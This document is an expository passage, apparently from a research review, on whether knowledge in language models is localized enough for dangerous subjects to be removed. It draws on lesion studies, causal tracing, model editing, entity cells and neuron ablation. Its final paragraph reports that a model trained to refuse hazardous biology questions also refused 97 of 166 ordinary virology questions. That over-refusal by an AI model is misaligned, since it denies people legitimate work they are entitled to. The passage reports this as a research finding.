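Bullinaria has a more general objection, which is that small networks produce double dissociations that disappear in larger ones. He measures how much a unit $i$ depends on a single unit $j$ by the ratio

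$$C = \frac{w_{ij}a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}a_k},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $i$. The ratio can exceed 1 because positive and negative inputs partly cancel out. In a network with 30 units in its middle layer, many ratios were well above 1, so losing a single unit could reverse an answer. With 100 units, very few were. Bullinaria concludes that individual units in small networks can act as modules, and that avoiding this may take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task requires. It is not clear whether the 200 middle units in Juola and Plunkett's network were enough. But Bullinaria did manage to produce a double dissociation in a large network with widely shared knowledge, by carefully balancing how common words were against how regular they were. Such cases therefore seem possible but harder to get than the small networks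 suggest.

Rare cases matter because researchers do not study patients at random. Juola and Plunkett imagine a neurologist in an emergency ward, where most people with head injuries have no particularly interesting combination of symptoms. Journals report the few who do. If the opposite deficits are the two ends of a bell curve, publishing only the ends would make them look like two distinct conditions.

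A larger study by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006 gives an idea of how rare the ends can be. Davies reports that they damaged a similar network 13,720 times, removing 1% of the connections each time. In 126 cases, the network kept at least 95% of its normal performance on regular verbs but no more than half on irregular ones. The reverse happened once. The chance that two damaged networks picked at random would show opposite losses is therefore

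$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}.$$

That seems to make chance a poor explanation for a double dissociation, but it depends on how many patients researchers looked at before they found one, which they seldom know. A researcher who could search all 13,720 networks, for example, would find the one reverse case and could pair it with any of the other 126.

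Plunkett and Bandelow also argue that random damage to a single system should make one deficit much more common than the other, as it did here. The split among published patients is less lopsided, with 61 worse on living things and 18 worse on artefacts. This is some evidence against the bell-curve explanation for category-specific deficits, although selective publication could have made the numbers more even.

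### Deleting the transistors of a game console

In all these examples, researchers might disagree about what the parts of the system do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510 transistors in the processor of an old Atari game console and deleted them one at a time. After each deletion, they checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

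Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and deleting any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Deleting one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only one. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that aren't specific to any game. They think the pattern would probably not hold for other games. The usual reasoning would still label a transistor a *Donkey Kong* transistor if deleting it stopped only that game.

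A transistor can look specific to one game simply because the researchers tested only two others. If they had tested a hundred games, many of the 385 transistors might have mattered for dozens. Tests of what a language model retains have the same limit, since a part that seems to serve only virology may also serve subjects that nobody tested.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Brains have much more redundancy than this chip, and an all-or-nothing test of whether a game starts is cruder than a naming test. They also suggest that deleting larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, and that lesions would be more informative if researchers could test one simple operation at a time. Their result therefore applies more strongly to deleting single neurons from a model than to damage to a large area of the brain.

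### Evidence rather than proof

Davies replies that these counterexamples refute a rule that hardly any neuropsychologist follows. Shallice himself complained that researchers had begun to treat a dissociation as logical proof of separate systems. Coltheart, another founder of the field, treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which researchers prefer the available theory that best accounts for all the evidence. A double dissociation can favour one theory over another without proving it, as KF's case did.

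Davies expresses this with Bayes' theorem. If $T_2$ is a theory with two separate systems, $T_1$ is a theory with one, and $DD$ is the double dissociation, then

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid DD)}{P(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{P(DD \mid T_2)}{P(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is how many times more likely the double dissociation is with two systems than with one. The second is the relative plausibility of the two theories beforehand. Strong evidence for a single system can therefore outweigh a double dissociation, even if the dissociation is more likely with two systems. The 1.3 in a million figure estimates $P(DD \mid T_1)$ for one network. Nobody in this debate seems to have measured the same probability for two systems, though Davies suggests doing so by training one route on regular verbs and another on irregular ones, then damaging both at random.

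Davies argues that the inference is stronger if the two patients have damage in different places, as Teuber originally required. The two opposite category-specific deficits tend to follow damage in different areas, and random damage to a uniform network would not produce that pattern. But the two shared units in the example above could also be in different places, so location is better evidence that two areas do different things than that each serves only one category.

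Chater also rejects double dissociation as a general method for finding the parts of the mind, but thinks that even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, some patients can read real words but not invented ones, which certain network models of reading have trouble explaining. Whether the evidence comes from one patient or two, it is informative only if the theories under consideration predict different results.

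The critics' simulations need the same scrutiny as the patient studies. The effect of deleting connections in Lambon Ralph and colleagues' network depended on which animals and objects it had learned about. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* also describes training that network on 20 sets of items generated from one template and then removing whole units. The average difference between animals and objects was close to zero and much smaller than the variation between sets, so the category that suffered more probably changed from one set to another. In a different network, trained on routine sequences of actions, every type of damage except shrinking the connections had equivalent effects. A simulation can therefore show that a single system could produce a certain deficit, but not that it would do so with other training data or another type of damage.

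Premise 2 is false as a general rule. A selective loss shows that damage can impair one ability more than another, and sometimes that the brain handles the two at least slightly differently. It does not show that some cut would remove all of one and leave the other intact, or that a researcher could find such a cut if it existed. Separate stores may still be the best explanation for patients such as EW, whose deficit was confined to animals.

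Researchers who study language models can avoid some of these problems. A neurologist sees each injury once, but as Juola and Plunkett point out, anyone with a trained network can damage it repeatedly and report the average effect instead of the most striking case. Researchers can also compare the effect of damaging the suspected part with that of damaging randomly chosen parts of the same size, and test many more topics than a patient could sit through. "How widely a single fact is spread in a language model" describes what such ablations have found.

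## How widely a single fact is spread in a language model

If a model kept each fact in a few weights of its own, a developer could in principle remove a dangerous subject one fact at a time. Premise 3, that language models store knowledge in a separable way, does not require this, because a subject could have its own region of the model even if the facts within it overlapped. But single facts are the easiest place to start, because a researcher can ask a model where the Space Needle is, change something inside the model and ask again. The question is whether the fact is localized, meaning a small, identifiable part of the model holds it and little else, or distributed, meaning many parts hold it jointly while also holding other things.

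### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Its MLP layers have 36,864 neurons in total. The researchers wanted to know which of them helped BERT complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of the right answer:

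$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The score is therefore how much probability the neuron adds when all the others stay as they are. The researchers repeated this for about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This should exclude neurons that respond to the grammar of one sentence.

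Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They had adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so this figure does not show that a fact occupies about four neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

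When the researchers silenced a fact's neurons, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average. A probability of 50% would drop to about 35%, so the rest of the network still accounted for most of it.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole types of fact by deleting the output of 20 neurons for each. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is $e^{\text{loss}}$ and is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Perplexity for people's places of birth doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while it rose by only 1% for other types of fact. But a starting perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT could hardly predict birthplaces even before the deletion, so there was little knowledge to erase. BERT was much better at predicting people's citizenship, for which perplexity rose only from 28 to 38. The most substantial erasure was of where people worked, which raised perplexity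 from 58 to 140 but also raised it by 10% for other facts.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) damaged a model's input, rather than removing parts of the model, and looked for the parts that could restore the correct answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

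In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal state at every word piece and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the last run, they keep the noise but replace one internal state with the saved clean version. If $P_*$ is the probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}$ is its probability after restoring the state $h$, the indirect effect of that state is

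$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}(\text{Seattle}) - P_*(\text{Seattle}).$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single internal state to its original value, at layer 15 and the last word piece of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that word piece, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLP steps and 1.6 for the attention steps. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

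Researchers using this method usually restore several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten, so it identifies a region of the model rather than a single layer. It also shows which states carry information about the answer, but the weights that supplied that information may be elsewhere.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. ROME treats $W_2$, the table of weights that produces an MLP layer's output, as a memory. Each pattern of neuron activations is a key that retrieves an output, called a value.

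To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first record the key $k_*$ that the name "Space Needle" produces, averaged over several contexts. They then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally they change the table to

$$\hat W_2 = W_2 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_2k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

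where $C$ records how the neurons' activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new table by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is close to zero if the two keys overlap very little.

The method worked well. After each of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the researchers checked whether the model now preferred the new, false answer to the true one. It did in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. They also asked about similar subjects for which the original answer was still correct. GPT-2 XL preferred that answer for 78.1% of them before editing and 75.4% afterwards.

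However, the edits work in only one direction. A model that now puts the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as the famous landmark in Seattle, and changing that takes a second edit. An edit can also leave a recognisable trace. ROME adds a table of numbers made by multiplying one column by one row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer from the weights.

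ROME shows that one layer can hold a new fact, but not that the same layer held the old one. The edited layer may outweigh what the other layers add to the running total, so a model edited to answer "Paris" may still contain everything that used to make it answer "Seattle". Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### How a model recalls a fact

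Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the whole process of recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion weights). For each model, they used about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

Only attention can carry information between words, so the researchers blocked the last word's attention to the subject's name, a few adjacent layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

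They then checked what the model had computed about the subject by that point. They converted the representation of the name into the 50 words most strongly associated with it, and counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. By the upper layers, nearly half did. For the American football player Joe Montana, the words included "NFL" and "quarterback".

Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps:

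1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the representation of its name.
2. Attention passes the relation to the last word.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to pick out the right fact.

The last step, in which the model picks out one fact, appeared in about 70% of predictions. It is carried out by units called attention heads, which often store links between subjects and facts in their own weights. A single fact may therefore depend on weights in early MLP layers and in much later attention layers. Since the early layers add facts about Joe Montana before the model picks one out, damage there could well affect several facts about him at once.

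### Where editing works

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, edited those layers one at a time with ROME, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the edit achieved:

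$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}.$$

At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

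Those percentages make the mismatch look a little worse than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

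Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit can override information that the model gathers in five or ten other layers. They still think tracing helps show where a model carries information, but that is a different question from where best to intervene.

Given Hase and colleagues' result, an edit that succeeds where tracing locates a fact is no longer good evidence that the fact was stored there, since the edit would probably have succeeded elsewhere too. However, the result comes from short questions about simple facts, models with at most 6 billion weights, and interventions on whole layers. Edit success might match tracing more closely in smaller parts of a model.

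### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that represent a particular person, place or thing. They call these entity cells, after an old neuroscience hypothesis that the brain might have a "grandmother cell", a neuron dedicated to one familiar person.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has more than half a million MLP neurons. They gave it prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", which have only the name in common, and recorded every neuron's activation at the end of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they expressed each activation as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

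$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

which is high for a neuron that responds strongly and about equally to every prompt with the name. The top neuron became the candidate cell.

They did this for 200 well-known subjects. For 99% of them, the candidate neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The same neuron usually ranked first for different spellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts. These neurons therefore seem to respond to the subject rather than just to a particular string of letters.

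To test whether the cells mattered, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cells' activations by negative numbers. With a multiplier of −3, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, the model lost much of what it could recall about the subject tied to that cell but otherwise still worked.

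Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is a harsher intervention than deleting the neuron, which would multiply the activation by 0. The factor of −3 makes the neuron push the representation in the opposite direction, three times as hard as normal. A model could easily tolerate losing a neuron and still fail when that neuron's effect is reversed and amplified. The results therefore show that altering these neurons in this way can block recall, but not that deleting them would be enough.

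The researchers then tried to make the model recall facts by setting a single cell. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average representation of all their subjects. They then set one cell to a value based on its activity when the name was present. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, and counted an answer as right if its first word piece was among the model's five most likely predictions. The model answered 63.3% of the questions correctly when they set the subject's own cell, and 1.8% when they set another subject's cell or none.

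The 63.3% figure is probably optimistic, because Yona and colleagues tried nine intervention strengths for each subject, up to 200 times the normal strength, and reported the best result. They also used only two questions per subject.

The effects were weaker in most other models. In the table, a neuron passes the recall test if setting it, sometimes with a few of the next best neurons, restores a reasonable share of the right answer's normal probability and does clearly better than the controls.

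| Model | Cells that passed the blocking test, of 200 | Of those, passed the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Further training did not seem to disturb the cells much. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 subjects had the same top neuron as before.

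Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some cells belong to more than one subject. Madrid shares its cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. A developer who disabled the cell for Madrid would probably damage the model's knowledge of the club too.

### Facts that need several layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They wanted to know how many layers have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and their method works as follows:

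1. Run the prompt and confirm that the model answers "German". Then run it with "Bill Gates" in place of "Angela Merkel", and save the internal states at the name.
2. Find out when the model has finished with the name. To do this, take the representation of "Angela Merkel" as it leaves a certain layer, and give every later layer that same copy. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the search.
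3. Find the layers that it needs before then. Start with the unprocessed name and jump ahead as many layers as possible, filling the skipped layers with the saved states for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers.
4. Repeat the previous step from the layer just reached, until the name needs no more processing.

The layers that remain form a path. The average path had 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen3. These figures count the unprocessed name as a step, so LLaMA needed about five layers and Qwen3 about seven. Only 33.1% of LLaMA's paths skipped any layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen3's. The "non-contiguous" in the title therefore describes Qwen3 much better than LLaMA, which usually needed every layer up to the end of the path.

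Hochman and colleagues then extended the search into later layers to look for other ways the model could reach the same answer. They found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen3. These paths were longer, at about nine steps in LLaMA and ten in Qwen3, and ended much deeper in the model. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path also worked when joined to the later part of the other.

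There may be more paths, because the search always takes the longest jump it can and does not try every combination. But it is unclear whether the models ever use the alternative paths in normal operation. The researchers found them only by forcing states into the network, and acknowledge that they could be unused leftovers from training.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Setting one neuron can restore a fact, which seems odd if the model needs several layers to recall it. The findings differ partly because the studies relied on different models. The entity cells were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test. Yona and colleagues found weaker evidence for the cells in the two models that Hochman and colleagues did test, Qwen3 8B and a version of LLaMA 3.1 8B. In LLaMA, only 5 of the 200 candidates passed both tests.

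The findings are also compatible within a single model. A neuron in layer 2 could establish that a sentence is about Obama, and the next few layers could then supply the facts about him. Yona and colleagues interpret their results this way, describing the cells as giving access to "distributed factual circuits". This also fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which early MLP layers add facts to the representation of a name.

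If that is right, disabling an entity cell is more like blocking a patient's access to knowledge than destroying the knowledge. The facts would still be in the weights, and a question that identified Obama only as the 44th president might reach them by another route. Further training might also restore access quickly, since the model would only have to relearn how to reach the facts.

Hochman and colleagues' evidence for distributed storage also has a gap, because a layer can be necessary for recalling a fact without storing any of it. They note that the layer might, for example, prepare the name so that a later layer can retrieve the fact, or convert the retrieved fact into a usable form. Their experiments are stronger evidence that recall takes several steps than that the fact is stored in several places.

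They also treat each layer as a single unit, although it contains an attention step and thousands of neurons. A path of five layers might depend on one neuron in each or on thousands. The method cannot distinguish these cases, so a fact spread across layers could still be quite concentrated within each one.

An experiment could connect the two lines of work by reversing a subject's entity cell and then forcing the model along an alternative path. If the model gave the answer again, the cell would be only one of several ways to reach the fact. Neither study tried this, and both used models of 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

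### Self-repair after ablation

The alternative paths may be unused in normal operation, but there is separate evidence that models compensate for damage. In a 2023 study cited by Hochman and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues ablated one component of a language model and found that others became active and partly took over, which they called the hydra effect. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup" attention heads, which do a job only when the heads that normally do it fail.

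This is possible because ablating a part changes the running total, and later parts respond to the change. It happens within a single run, without retraining, unlike the recovery in Chen and colleagues' simulation of encephalitis.

Self-repair makes ablation harder to interpret. Suppose that a part normally adds $c$ to the score of the right answer, and that later parts add an extra $r$ when it is missing. Ablating the part then lowers the score by only

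$$c - r.$$

If $c$ is 3 and $r$ is 2, the part seems to contribute 1. If $r$ is also 3, the part seems to contribute nothing, even though the model relies on it in every normal run. This might be one reason silencing the knowledge neurons in BERT lowered the probability of the right answer by only 29%, but no one appears to have tested that.

To remove a fact, a developer would have to remove the backups as well as the part the model normally uses. Ablating one part at a time could miss the backups, because removing only a backup that is inactive in normal runs has no effect.

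### Whether knowledge neurons store facts

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that knowledge neurons strengthen or suppress information that attention has already brought in from elsewhere, rather than storing facts.

Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts, and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. On average, about seven of the 20 came from the same group of 27 neurons, and some neurons appeared for nearly every prompt. If the neurons held particular facts, we would expect a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter to involve different neurons. Silencing the top 20 also raised the probability of the right answer, by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh then copied the neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's, but none of the five attempts transferred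 the fact.

These tests are very small and cover only the last layer of one small model. That layer is also unlikely to hold facts if Geva and colleagues are right that early MLP layers supply them. Balogh chose it partly because it has an unusually clear structure that no earlier layer shares. Dai and colleagues did find most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's upper layers, but those neurons hardly overlapped between different types of fact, so they may well be different from what Balogh studied. Balogh leaves open whether the argument applies to BERT.

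An experiment by Meng and colleagues gives some independent reason to doubt that knowledge neurons are good places to change facts. After they edited these neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing. But given what Hase and colleagues found, a failed edit is not strong evidence about where the original fact is stored either.

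### More concepts than neurons

None of these methods would find a separate place for every fact if models have too few neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were already discussing in 1986 how a network could represent a concept as a pattern across several units. The modern version of this idea is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

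Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts. A concept's reading is found by multiplying each neuron's activity by its value in that concept's pattern, adding the results and treating a negative total as zero. The last two columns show each concept's reading when only that concept is present and one neuron is missing. With both neurons, the reading would be 1.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading without neuron 1 | Reading without neuron 2 |
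|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25, same as for C |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25, same as for B |

With both neurons, the network can tell the concepts apart unless they all occur at once and cancel out. No deletion removes B alone. Deleting neuron 1 removes A and weakens B and C, although they stay recognisable, while deleting neuron 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable.

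A theoretical result suggests why real models might rely on overlap. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP layer in which each word's pattern is completely independent of the others. The layer uses three neurons to link a subject with an answer, such as Jack with Boston: one to retrieve the answer, one the subject and one the relation between them. A developer could delete those three neurons without affecting any fact about other pairs.

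The drawback is the layer's size. Storing 10,000 facts about 1,000 subjects, with 10 relations and 1,000 answers, could take up to 30,000 neurons and about 120 million weights, or 12,000 weights per fact, even without the neurons for pairs that no fact connects. Huang and colleagues note that if the patterns can overlap, the number of weights needs to grow only a little faster than the number of facts. A model that must fit a lot of knowledge into a limited number of weights would therefore probably learn overlapping patterns, which would rule out such neat deletions.

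Overlap does not rule out every precise change, however. ROME does not delete neurons. It changes how a layer responds to one pattern of activity across all of them, so it can affect one fact among many that share the same neurons. The difficulty is that patterns with some overlap also change each other's outputs. After $m$ separate edits to one layer, the output for an unrelated pattern $k$ has changed by roughly

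$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Lambda_i\,(C^{-1}k_i)^{\top}k.$$

Each edit may have only a tiny effect on other patterns, as it did when Meng and colleagues edited one fact at a time. But removing a subject such as virology could take thousands of edits, and many of the patterns that should stay the same, such as those for vaccines and ordinary cell biology, are probably close to the ones a developer would want to change.

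## Whether dangerous knowledge forms a separate category

Even if a model spreads each fact over many weights, it could store all its virology in one part and all its cookery in another. A developer could then remove the virology without knowing where any single fact was. That would satisfy premise 3, that language models store knowledge in a separable way. Premise 4 also requires dangerous knowledge to be one of the subjects that a model stores separately.

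### Similar representations and separate weights

Language models arrange concepts by meaning. Researchers often study this with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features each respond to one recognisable concept. For *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), researchers ran 10,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and recorded which features responded in the same passage. Features that responded together tended to lie close together in the model's space of representations. They formed large groups, one of which responded mostly to code and mathematics. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites later work which found that the geometric relations between categories in language models reflect their relations in meaning.

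It is tempting to conclude that code and mathematics have their own part of the model. But a representation is a pattern of activity, and very different patterns can pass through the same weights. In this invented example, two neurons represent three subjects:

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Similarity to virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Immunology | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
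| Cookery | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.28 |

A map of these representations would show the two biological subjects close together and cooking far away. But all three subjects use both neurons, and deleting neuron 1 would damage cooking as much as virology.

Clustering can make removal harder, because editing the output for one pattern also shifts the outputs for patterns that overlap with it. With the simplest kind of edit, the shift is proportional to the similarity in the last column, so an edit to virology would shift immunology 96% as much as virology itself, and cookery 28% as much. More careful methods such as ROME reduce these side effects, but they can't reduce them as much when two patterns are nearly the same.

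### Experts that specialise in something else

A mixture of experts seems the most likely kind of model to have separate weights for a subject. Each of its layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks only a few of them for each word piece. If one expert handled virology, a developer could delete it.

Ordinary training does not seem to produce many experts like that. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) collected the passages on which each of several hundred experts had the strongest effect, and had a language model describe what the expert did. Most did narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or completing the endings of chemical names. A few were closer to subject specialists, including one that dealt mostly with patents and legal documents and another that dealt mostly with the administrative geography of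 Iran.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found less order. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert that specialised in one subject should have all 20 features in the same group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average. Features picked at random would have fallen into about 16.6, so the experts have a little thematic coherence.

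The two studies may disagree partly because Herbst and colleagues looked only at the 20 passages with the strongest effect, which could make an expert seem more specialized than it usually is. Neither found that broad subjects such as biology generally have their own experts.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Unrelated subjects rarely come up in the same passage, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other, much as unrelated concepts can share neurons. Developers also usually penalise a model during training for overusing some experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each over many experts to avoid the penalty. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, the other model they studied, because its batches contained 4 million word pieces and probably covered many subjects.

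### Neurons that matter for a subject

There is more organisation by subject at the level of neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributed when six models read text on medicine, mathematics, code and other material. Their score for a neuron is

$$I = \lVert w\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\,a_t)^2},$$

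where $p_t$ is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert at word piece $t$, $a_t$ is the neuron's activation, and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the size of what the neuron adds to the output when active.

The researchers took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The neurons were spread across experts that were also used for other subjects, which helps explain why studies of whole experts have found so little organization by subject.

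However, the neurons a model uses depend on the format of the text as well as its subject, so they do not simply store knowledge of that subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary text with multiple-choice questions on the same subject, the overlap in neurons averaged only 35%, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Most of the top neurons for one kind of text were also top neurons for at least one other kind.

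Still, deleting the top 10% of neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to almost zero in all six models, some of which had scored above 90%. Deleting a random 10% never lowered a score on any test by more than 16 points. But the researchers tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had deleted. The results therefore show that programming depends on those neurons, but not whether other abilities do too.

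An earlier study did test both. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ranked MLP neurons by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average activation on the forget set}}{\text{average activation on the retain set} + \epsilon},$$

ignoring whether activations were positive or negative. Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. They deleted the highest-scoring 2%, recalculated the scores in case backup neurons had taken over, and repeated the process. In the largest version they tested of OPT, a family of models from Meta, removing about 80% of the ability to predict code cost about 20% of the ability to predict general text. A more modest reduction of 35% in code cost 5%.

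How well a subject separated depended on what had to be kept. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. In models that classify images, birds separated well from everything else. Removing dangerous virology while keeping the rest of biology is probably closer to the harder case of removing Python while keeping other code.

Later researchers moved from deleting neurons to changing individual weights. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, found that deleting weights worked much better than deleting whole neurons because it is more precise. This suggests that subjects share neurons more than they share weights. Even so, the effects of deleting weights did not reliably survive retraining.

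### Whether "dangerous" is a kind of knowledge

People group animals together by features they share. Most animals have legs and eyes and move by themselves, and a system that learns from examples can pick up on this. But knowledge counts as dangerous because of what someone could do with it. A dangerous fact about computers may have nothing else in common with one about biological viruses. It may also be like a harmless fact from the same textbook page in almost every way.

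Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacturing, which requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. The same fact can also be dangerous at one time and harmless at another. A description of a software flaw is useful to attackers until everyone has installed the fix, after which it is mostly of historical interest.

Pretraining puts little pressure on a model to sort facts by how dangerous they are, because the possible misuse of a fact rarely affects which word comes next. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes hazardous and harmless capabilities as lying close together on one continuous surface, with an "operational safety boundary" between them. This seems right, and it means developers have to decide where the boundary goes rather than simply find it in the model.

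Lee and colleagues measured the overlap in a model with 14 billion weights. They recorded the model's internal state just before it answered each question and reduced the 5,120 numbers in that state to the two dimensions that varied most. The region that held 90% of the hazardous biology questions from WMDP also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions from a general exam. Some of this overlap may come from the reduction, since groups that are separate in 5,120 dimensions can overlap in two. But the overlap also had a practical effect, since the model refused 97 of the 166 ordinary virology questions after the researchers trained it only to refuse hazardous ones.

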